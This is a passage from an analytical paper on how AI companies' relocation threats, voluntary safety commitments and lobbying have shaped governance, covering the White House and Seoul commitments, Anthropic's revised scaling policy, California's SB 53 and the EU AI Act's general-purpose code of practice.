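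### How an agreement can weaken an exit threat

In the earlier example, a data centre was worth 70 at home under the rule and 95 abroad. Suppose the foreign country agrees to adopt the same rule, which costs the company 30 there too. The foreign site is now worth 65, so the company stays at home and the threat disappears.

The company has good reason to oppose such an agreement. Without it, the threat might persuade the home government to drop the rule, leaving the company with 100 instead of 70. A competitor that has already built its data centres and cannot move them may support the agreement, because it expects to pay for the rule anyway and wants companies abroad to pay too.

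Suppose a data centre is worth 20 to the home government in jobs and taxes, a safety rule is worth 15, and the company threatens to build elsewhere if the rule is adopted. Acting alone, the government has to choose, and it gives up the rule. An agreement that binds the alternative locations lets it have both, for a total of 35. Because the threat makes the outcome without an agreement worse for a government that wants the rule, it gives that government a reason to accept a common rule, even if it must make concessions on other subjects. Company pressure that limits what a government can do alone may therefore widen its win-set (the range of agreements it would accept) for agreements that also bind those locations.

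Whether those alternative countries will sign an agreement depends partly on what the home government would do without one. If it would drop its rule, the foreign country would never get the data centre and loses little by signing. But if the home government would keep the rule, the foreign country gains a data centre by staying out, and will want something in return for joining.

An agreement does not need to include every country. It can leave out a third country where the data centre would be worth 60, but leaving out one where it would be worth 80 would revive the threat to relocate. For AI, only countries with enough electricity and access to advanced chips could revive the threat. The US government could reduce their number further by refusing chip licences to countries that stay out.

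A company cannot avoid an agreement on product standards by moving. If the United States adopted the same rule on voice assistants as the EU, Apple could no longer withhold Siri AI from Europeans over that rule while offering it to Americans. It would have to comply or give up the product in both markets, and losing both would cost far more than a delay in Europe alone.

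## Voluntary commitments as a starting point or a substitute for agreements

Companies can make promises to governments as well as threats. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law compels a company to make or keep, such as letting outsiders test a model before its release. Since 2023, governments have collected these promises and put them into international texts. The promises can become the first draft of a binding agreement, but they can also give governments an excuse not to negotiate one.

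### From the White House to New Delhi

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House set out the commitments in three pages, which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examine closely. The companies promised to:

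- search their models for dangers and let outsiders do the same (red-teaming)
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
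- develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

The first version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any already released. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force, which suggests that the White House saw them as temporary.

Later that year the governments of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI after talks called the Hiroshima AI Process. Some of its 11 commitments overlap with the White House's, including the protection of model weights. Others cover data protection and technical standards. Wang and colleagues note that companies have not signed this code in the way they signed the White House commitments.

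In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The first 16 companies to sign included the Chinese developer Zhipu and the French developer Mistral. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the published text, which does not name its drafters but opens by repeating the White House promises almost item by item. Beyond these, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable". Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

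The Seoul text also called for companies to set their thresholds with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and in line with any relevant international agreements. At the same summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would aim to develop shared thresholds before the French summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. China was not among them. If the ministers had succeeded, shared thresholds could have replaced the ones each company set for itself.

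The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no shared thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some policymakers saw Paris as the start of a shift from governance to commerce.

That shift continued in New Delhi in February 2026. India's government announced two new commitments, signed by companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). The companies agreed to publish anonymous statistics on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, complained that child safety, national security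 and loss of control "didn't make it to the official outcome".

The United States and China both endorsed the India AI Impact Summit's non-binding declaration. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that Washington may support voluntary cooperation even though it opposes formal global governance. The American win-set may therefore include such declarations but exclude a binding treaty. Companies did not necessarily cause this, since India wanted to discuss development and the Trump administration had its own objections to central oversight.

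### How a promise can widen or narrow a win-set

A company that keeps a voluntary commitment shows other governments and companies that the measure is feasible. It also has a reason to want the measure made compulsory, because its competitors would then have to pay for it too. For example, a cloud provider that already checks its customers' identities may lobby for an agreement that requires such checks, which would widen its government's win-set. A developer that signed a commitment but never kept it has no such motive, because it would have to start paying for the measure itself.

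A promise can narrow the win-set by making the no-agreement outcome look better. In the earlier example of a limit on AI training, a government that gave developers' losses a weight of 0.5 valued a limit of strictness s at 8s − s². It would accept a strictness of up to 8, and the other government insisted on at least 7. Now suppose that voluntary commitments already achieve a strictness of 2. The home government values this at 8 × 2 − 2² = 12, so it will accept an agreement only if

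8s − s² ≥ 12, or 2 ≤ s ≤ 6

The talks now fail. They also fail if officials believe the companies will keep their promises, even if the companies do nothing. A company that wants to avoid a limit of 7 therefore has reason to promise 2.

The two effects can occur together. If keeping the promise showed that the limit cost developers 3s instead of 4s, the strictest limit acceptable to the government would rise from 6 to 6.5. The government would accept a limit of 7 only if the cost fell to 2s.

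Officials' papers could help to separate the two effects. If promises narrow the win-set, the papers should show officials citing them as a reason to drop or postpone a binding measure. If promises widen it, the papers should show officials copying their wording into drafts, and companies that keep their promises should be lobbying for the binding version. Researchers could also check whether promised measures become binding sooner than others. But companies tend to promise cheap measures, which governments find easier to impose anyway, so this comparison would exaggerate the effect of the promises.

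The public evidence points both ways. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). Voluntary commitments seem to have narrowed what the government would consider, although a department that had never planned to legislate might have said the same. Within months of companies' first voluntary commitments to the White House, President Biden issued an executive order that imposed some mandatory requirements. His successor rescinded the order, but the voluntary commitments stayed in place.

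### Whether companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They searched for what each of the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 75.6 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

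The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, did worst with 13 per cent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September.

Scores varied even more between promises. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

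A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves, and some signatories barely develop models of their own. A high score doesn't show that the company changed its behaviour after signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they did differently.

Some promises were more specific. At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems for testing before release. Computer Weekly cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute this access.

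The Seoul promise to publish a framework is also easy to check. The deadline was the Paris summit in February 2025. Four more companies had joined the original 16, and 12 of the 20 had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR had earlier noted in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung's framework covered AI on devices. Six others had published nothing, including Mistral and all three Chinese signatories.

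The published frameworks are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The standard was demanding for a young industry, and the study assessed companies' written policies rather than their conduct. But in many frameworks, companies write that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, so an outsider could not tell whether they had broken a commitment.

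These findings weaken the case that promises give companies a reason to bind their competitors, since many signatories have not yet taken on the burden of keeping them. They also weaken the case for relying on promises instead of an agreement, if officials know about the gaps.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The most closely watched promise, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, predated the Seoul commitments. Published in September 2023, it was the first framework of its kind. If a model became capable of helping someone build a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. If it could not do so in time, it would pause training or deployment. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

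On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic would delay a highly capable model only in certain cases, such as when the company had a clear lead or when all its competitors had strong safeguards and it did not. It kept its existing safeguards and added regular reports on the risks of its models.

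Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons for the change. It said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a company could not meet the highest security standards alone, since resisting the most capable state hackers would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act together. It reported that this had mostly not happened, because ambiguous test results were weak grounds for collective action. This is direct testimony that a promise failed to widen the range of binding safeguards governments would accept, but it comes from a company justifying its decision to drop the promise.

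Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old commitment was never absolute. Its second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to cross a threshold. They prefer an open change because keeping that clause would have tempted the company to understate the additional risk from its own models. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

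Other critics care more about the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people had relied on the promise and that breaking it makes future coordination between companies and governments harder. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic, who says the company's employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Habryka still thinks Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy, as long as people hold the company accountable for having made the promise.

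The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, as Anthropic did. But the commitment in that text not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high has no exception for competition.

Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause. Anthropic's example may not have been the cause, because Stelling and colleagues had found weakened commitments in company frameworks before the change, and several companies already measured their risks against those of competitors.

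This could make an international agreement easier or harder to reach. Officials who had counted on Anthropic to stop by itself now have more reason to want a binding limit. In the example above, the strictest limit the government would accept returns from 6 to 8 if it no longer expects anything from voluntary commitments. But a foreign government that has watched companies drop their promises may refuse any agreement that relies on their word instead of inspections, which are harder to negotiate.

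### From a promise to a law in California

Publishing a safety framework is one promise that did become law. Companies began voluntarily, with Anthropic's policy in 2023 and the Seoul commitments in 2024. California's legislature then passed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing before release and made developers liable for some harms. Much of the technology industry and several California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

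Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, it applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which meant about five to eight companies at the time.

Companies disagreed about SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it after weeks of negotiations over the wording, while OpenAI lobbied against such legislation, according to *SB 53, the landmark AI transparency bill, is now law in California*. Meta set up a state super PAC that August. Two trade associations whose members include some of the large developers urged Governor Newsom to veto the bill, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. After he signed it, Meta called it "a positive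 step" and OpenAI said it was "pleased" that the law created a path towards harmonisation with federal rules.

This history supports the idea that promises show a measure is feasible. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, observes that SB 53 made compulsory what a few developers were already doing. The evidence that signatories want to bind their competitors is more mixed. Anthropic's behavior fits that idea. But OpenAI and Meta had also published frameworks, so the law should have required few changes from them, and neither championed it. They may have feared stricter rules later, or preferred one federal law to a different law in each state.

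New York has passed a similar requirement, and the EU's code for general-purpose AI also calls for a framework. An international agreement to publish frameworks would therefore add little to what the largest American developers already have to do, so the US government should accept it more easily. An agreement to stop deploying dangerous models would be much harder to accept, because SB 53 did not make that part of the Seoul promise a general duty.

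The law also leaves much of each framework's content to the company. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less. Anthropic meets its legal duties partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can keep more ambitious goals in its Responsible Scaling Policy without necessarily making them enforceable.

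## The European Union's AI Act and its code for general-purpose models

California's legislature wrote into law something that developers were already doing voluntarily. The European Union passed its law, the AI Act, first and then had experts write a voluntary code that explains how to comply with the part covering general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can do many different tasks.

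The Act is the result of bargaining among governments. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it and enforces its rules on general-purpose models. Ministers from the member states, who meet in the Council of the EU, had to agree on a text with the directly elected European Parliament. A European company can therefore influence the rules for 27 countries by persuading its own government, and an American company can ask Washington to put pressure on Brussels.

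### France, Germany and Italy resist binding rules

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In June 2023 Parliament added duties for developers of foundation models, then the usual term for general-purpose models. That autumn the French government opposed any regulation of these models, and Germany and Italy joined it. On 10 November the news site Euractiv reported that the whole law was at risk.

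In a joint paper that month, the three governments called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposed "un-tested norms", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Under their proposal, developers would publish model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails, and a new body could check them. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) adds that sanctions would come only after systematic breaches of the codes and a study of what had gone wrong. A Parliament official told Euractiv that the paper was "a declaration of war".

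Under the EU's voting rules, four countries can block a law in the Council if they have more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half, so they needed only one more country to block the Act. A company that could persuade these three governments had a good chance of removing strict rules on foundation models from what the Council would accept.

Two start-ups, the French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha, had unusually good access to senior officials and politicians. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) described how they used it, drawing on research by two other watchdogs. Mistral had 22 employees and had existed for just over two months when it met the head of the Commission's digital department. Mistral and another French AI company, Dust, also dined with President Emmanuel Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu,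 wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the highest level of the state make an announcement based on it the next. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and its founder, Jonas Andrulis, also met the entire cabinet at its August retreat.

Aleph Alpha's lobbying papers called for rules on the uses of AI models but not on the models themselves. In their joint paper, the three governments wrote that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". The match is close, but it does not prove that the company changed the German government's mind. According to an internal memo from April 2023, the economy ministry already wanted to be "visible" in AI because the subject was getting so much press. Governments that want national champions may also protect them without much prompting, and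 *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) concludes that the three governments acted essentially to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

Cédric O was a French minister before he became Mistral's main lobbyist. In 2022, while still in office, he said Europe needed more regulation, even if that meant having different rules from the United States. A year later he helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. By then his own interests had changed, but so had France's, because it now had a promising AI developer that it could lose.

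Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, they dropped most of the binding duties that Parliament had proposed, including checks on fundamental rights. Most general-purpose models now face only transparency rules. Models that pose "systemic risk" have heavier duties, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. Corporate Europe Observatory believed that only GPT-4 exceeded this threshold at the time. *Taxonomy to Regulation* attributes the Act's exceptions for open-source models largely to the three governments.

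Still, the Act created legal duties backed by fines, not the self-regulation the governments had wanted. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis said it was "fine".

American developers also gained. People involved in the talks told the journalist Luca Bertuzzi that Microsoft, Google and others lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral, and Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to find out whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. Mistral could have lobbied as it did without acting for Microsoft, since developers in different countries share an interest in looser product standards, as in Maggi and Ossa's model.

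### Thirteen experts and about 1,000 participants

The Act's duties for general-purpose models were vague, partly because legislators had added them late. As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, the bodies that normally write technical standards could not fill in the details in time, so the Act provided for a code of practice. A company that does not sign the code must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

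In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They chaired four working groups and produced drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. About 1,000 interested parties commented, including national governments, AI companies, publishers and digital rights groups, as Haeck reported in *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (2025).

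Companies that develop general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies were invited, nearly half of the total, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Other participants attended large online meetings where they had to submit questions in advance and vote on them. They could not unmute themselves and could respond to a speaker only with emojis. Organisers had promised minutes of the developers' workshops, but these participants did not receive them. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the March draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

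The companies believed they were the ones at a disadvantage. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. CCIA, a trade association for large technology companies, pointed out that developers made up only 5 per cent of the participants even though the code was about them. But developers could question the chairs directly, which made their small share of the participants less of a disadvantage.

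The workshops had a practical justification, because only the developers knew which measures they could carry out. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the process "could be seen as a compromise", since the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society.

The companies' greatest advantage was that the code needed their signatures. In Putnam's terms, they had to ratify it. A developer will sign if following the code is less burdensome than proving compliance by another method, but will refuse if the drafters add measures that make it more burdensome. The drafters can then regain the signature by removing measures, or the Commission can demand more proof from companies that do not sign. The Commission did some of both. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, promised signatories "increased trust" and a "reduced administrative burden".

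Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that some officials had weakened their own position by treating signatures from large American companies as the measure of success. Companies also stood to lose much less by refusing to sign than by leaving the EU market, a threat OpenAI's chief executive had briefly raised in 2023. Nemitz and Oueslati pointed out that the Commission had a strong alternative, because it could formally adopt the code, or a stricter version, without any signatures, which would make its measures the official test of compliance.

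### What changed between the drafts

The second draft of the code listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess and reduce. Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for this requirement to become optional, according to lobbying papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. The third draft listed discrimination among "other types of risk for potential consideration". The final code requires these developers to always assess four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Discrimination is not one of the four, though developers must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

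The companies' request had some legal basis. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler models can also discriminate against job applicants. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, so the drafters could have kept discrimination on the list. Eight current and former members of Parliament expressed "great concern" about the change, and Fortune (2025) reported similar warnings from lawmakers who helped write the Act. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said the code should not be "designed primarily to make AI model providers happy".

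Copyright caused the most intense lobbying. Earlier drafts required developers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that this would force them to prove that they had complied with copyright law. The third draft, in March, required only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", and the final code favoured the companies further by including no separate duty to check such datasets. Their objection had some basis, because a developer cannot easily trace the owner of every text in a collection of billions, but a developer could ask the supplier how the data was gathered. Writers' groups said that authors could not enforce their rights without knowing which works a developer had used.

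Companies also resisted outside evaluation of their models, though less fiercely than they resisted the copyright rules, according to a non-profit employee who followed the talks. The final code still requires independent external evaluation of the most capable models, with exceptions such as for a model that is similar to one already shown to be safe.

The companies would score nearly full marks for preference attainment on the discrimination and dataset provisions, and lower on outside evaluation. Three provisions are too few for a general score, and critics chose the two on which the companies did best.

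### The lobbying investigation and the ombudsman complaint

Most public information about the companies' private requests comes from an investigation that Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl published in April 2025. They interviewed insiders, several of them anonymous, and analysed lobbying papers that Google, Microsoft and the employers' federation BusinessEurope had sent to national governments, as well as a confidential paper from Meta. They compared the companies' requests with changes between the second and third drafts of the code. They concluded that large technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and won a much weaker code.

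The lobbying papers are strong evidence of what companies wanted. The identical wording suggests that Google and Microsoft coordinated or copied from a common source, such as a trade association. But the investigators campaign against corporate influence and concentrated on requests that the drafters granted. They had no internal papers from the chairs showing why the text changed. The chairs could have moved discrimination off the list because they agreed with the companies' reading of the Act, or because national governments insisted.

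According to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Regnier denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. That claim is hard to reconcile with the developers' workshops, which supporters of the code also confirm took place. The chairs do not appear to have answered the criticism in public.

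The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the Commission's AI Office run the process. Wavestone, a French firm, had won a Microsoft "Partner of the Year" award in 2024 and had a contract to help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant. Accenture, which sells AI services and works with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, had bought the Italian firm Intellera. A third contractor, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants summarised participants' written comments for the drafters, which would have given the consultants some influence over which objections stood out.

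Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reports that in May 2025 the two groups announced a complaint concerning Wavestone and Intellera to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Christoph Demmke, an expert on conflicts of interest, had told the investigators that business ties were not automatically a conflict and that the Commission had wide discretion. The ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three ongoing inquiries into AI, none of which concerns the consultants.

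One of those inquiries does concern the code. The Act requires developers to keep up-to-date information on how much energy their models use, but the code seems to exempt them in some circumstances. A member of the European Parliament complained, and the Commission replied that it could judge only whether the code as a whole was adequate. In *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to justify that position.

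### The American government's letter

American companies mainly objected that the code went beyond the Act. Google, Meta and CCIA all made this argument. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was milder and said the code could be helpful if it did not contain too many competing demands.

In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU made the same objection in a letter to the Commission, writing that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act." *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reported that the Mission also sent the letter to several European governments and opposed adopting the code in its current form. The Mission asked the Commission to pause the Act, or at least to fix the code's flaws, according to MLex's *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice*. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that the Mission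 had suggested deleting some provisions.

The letter arrived during a trade dispute. In February President Trump had threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes and fines on American technology companies, and Vice President JD Vance had warned in Paris that European regulation could "kill" AI. DLA Piper expected the two sides to discuss their differences over AI rules in any trade talks, as Europe tried to avoid higher tariffs.

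Such pressure leaves Europe worse off if there is no agreement, so a government that fears tariffs may accept a trade deal that weakens the code. It may also limit American negotiators, who would find it awkward to accept an international agreement based on the code after telling Europe that it was excessive.

The letter cannot have caused the changes on discrimination and copyright in the third draft, which came out a month earlier. Washington's warnings in February could have contributed to them. The Mission did not get the pause it asked for. The Commission let the 2 May deadline for the code pass, but told reporters it would not back down, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025 as planned. The letter's effect on the code's final wording is harder to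 know. Caroli and Uuk wrote in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (2025) that the experts and the AI Office had spent the last two months trying to accommodate industry's concerns as far as possible.

The public evidence also doesn't show that companies asked for the letter. The Trump administration disliked European digital rules in general and could have used the companies' arguments because they were convenient. In *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* (Kroet, 2025), an AI Office official said that American companies did not seem to have changed their attitude to the code after Trump took office. Nemitz and Oueslati thought that some had, and that they were refusing to sign in order to show support for the administration.

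### European companies ask for a delay

European companies were pressing the Commission too. On 30 June 2025, 33 start-up founders and investors published a letter that called the code "incomplete". On 3 July, 46 chief executives asked the EU for a two-year delay to its rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and law enforcement. The American venture capital firm General Catalyst had brought their coalition together. According to BeBeez, the signatories included the founders of Mistral and of the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, as well as Mercedes-Benz and Siemens Energy.

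These companies did not all have the same interests. Mistral would have to follow the rules for general-purpose models, whereas Mercedes-Benz mainly buys AI from others. A buyer can benefit when suppliers must explain what their models can and cannot do, so Mercedes-Benz probably signed mainly because of the high-risk rules. Caroli and Uuk noted that Mensch had said only three months earlier that regulation was not Europe's problem.

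The Commission ruled out a pause, and it received the final code on 10 July, according to the law firm King & Spalding (2025). The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the whole code. Google had earlier suggested it might not take part, so that warning was at least partly a bargaining position. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

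On 18 July, Meta announced that it would not sign the code, saying the text created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It had already said in February, five months before the text was final, that it would not sign. The concessions in later drafts did not change its position, either because its objections were too fundamental for redrafting to resolve or because it valued the refusal for other reasons.

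xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and complained that the copyright rules overreached. It still has to meet the Act's duties on transparency and copyright, but must show compliance in its own way.

### The Digital Omnibus and enforcement

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the proposals with positions that large technology companies had lobbied for, and blames the companies, the Trump administration and the European far right for the roll-back. The companies' lobbying budgets in Brussels gave them the means to influence the proposals.

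European industry also played a large part in the changes to the AI Act. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz backed easier rules for industrial AI, and a spokesperson for the German manufacturer Siemens called for an end to "double regulation", according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. Negotiations broke down over how to treat AI inside products such as toys and medical devices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reported that Germany's Social Democrats had warned that the proposed changes would help foreign companies more than European ones.

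The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 moved the deadline for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and the deadline for AI in products such as machinery and toys from August 2027 to August 2028. They also softened a duty to train staff in the use of AI. But legislators added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban starts on 2 December 2026, according to Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026).

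The chief executives' letter allows a rough measure of how far the changes met industry's demands.

| Rules | Delay requested | Delay granted | Preference attainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most high-risk systems | 24 months | 16 months | 0.67 |
| High-risk AI in products | 24 months | 12 months | 0.5 |
| General-purpose models | 24 months | none | 0 |

Thousands of companies that build or use high-risk systems got a delay, but the frontier developers most affected by the code did not. One possible reason is that the delays had powerful supporters in European industry, such as Siemens. Another is that the code was ready when the rules for general-purpose models took effect, whereas the technical standards for high-risk systems were late.

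The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had published an account of how its practices matched the code (Daws, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, 2026). On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. It expected developers to have signed the code or to be complying with all three chapters in another way (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

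By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Voluntary commitments had not given any government the power to demand such answers.

### Whether companies weakened the code or made it workable

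The main argument for the concessions is that a code nobody signed would have failed. One civil society participant said the code would be "a joke" without the companies, and that the drafters had to give them enough to get their signatures. Most leading American developers signed. The final text still requires them to assess severe risks, use outside evaluators and report serious incidents, under a law that now provides for penalties.

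However, the Commission may have conceded more than it needed to. Developers that wanted to sell in Europe had to obey the Act whether or not they signed the code, and the Commission could have adopted a code without them. Many were already doing much of what the safety chapter required. They had published safety frameworks under the Seoul commitments, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, acknowledged that the code largely matched industry's best practice. A company has little reason to refuse a code that mostly describes what it already does, so the drafters could probably have asked for somewhat more on safety without losing many signatures.

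The need to make the code workable is a weak explanation for the change on discrimination, because large developers already test their models for bias. The best defence of that change is legal and rests on the Act's definition of systemic risk. Workability better explains the changes to the copyright rules, but dropping the duty to check datasets altogether went further than the practical problem required. The requirement for outside evaluation suggests that the drafters could keep a demand that companies disliked.

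The code's effect depends heavily on enforcement. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the code leaves developers considerable discretion over how they comply, and officials can interpret that discretion narrowly or generously. In November 2026, three non-profits, two members of Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to enforce the code fully. They warned that its most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

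### The code as a model for other countries

Another country could copy the safety chapter without the rest. xAI's partial signature suggests that frontier developers find this chapter easier to accept than the copyright rules. An international agreement with similar duties would add little cost for signatories, as for companies covered by California's law, so these companies might help widen the American win-set for agreements on safety frameworks and incident reports. They would be more likely to narrow it on copyright.

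A smaller country would have trouble repeating the process. The EU could press companies to cooperate because few of them can afford to lose its market, but developers might ignore a code from a country with a few million customers. Such a country could instead accept compliance with the European code as proof that a model meets its own rules. This would require almost no extra work from developers, but the country would also adopt the EU's compromises, including any gaps between the code and the Act, such as the one on energy use.

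A country that writes its own code could avoid some of the EU's difficulties by publishing minutes of its meetings with developers and explaining each major change between drafts. Researchers could then tell more easily whether a company had won a concession through evidence or through pressure. Deciding in advance what would happen if companies refused to sign would also help.

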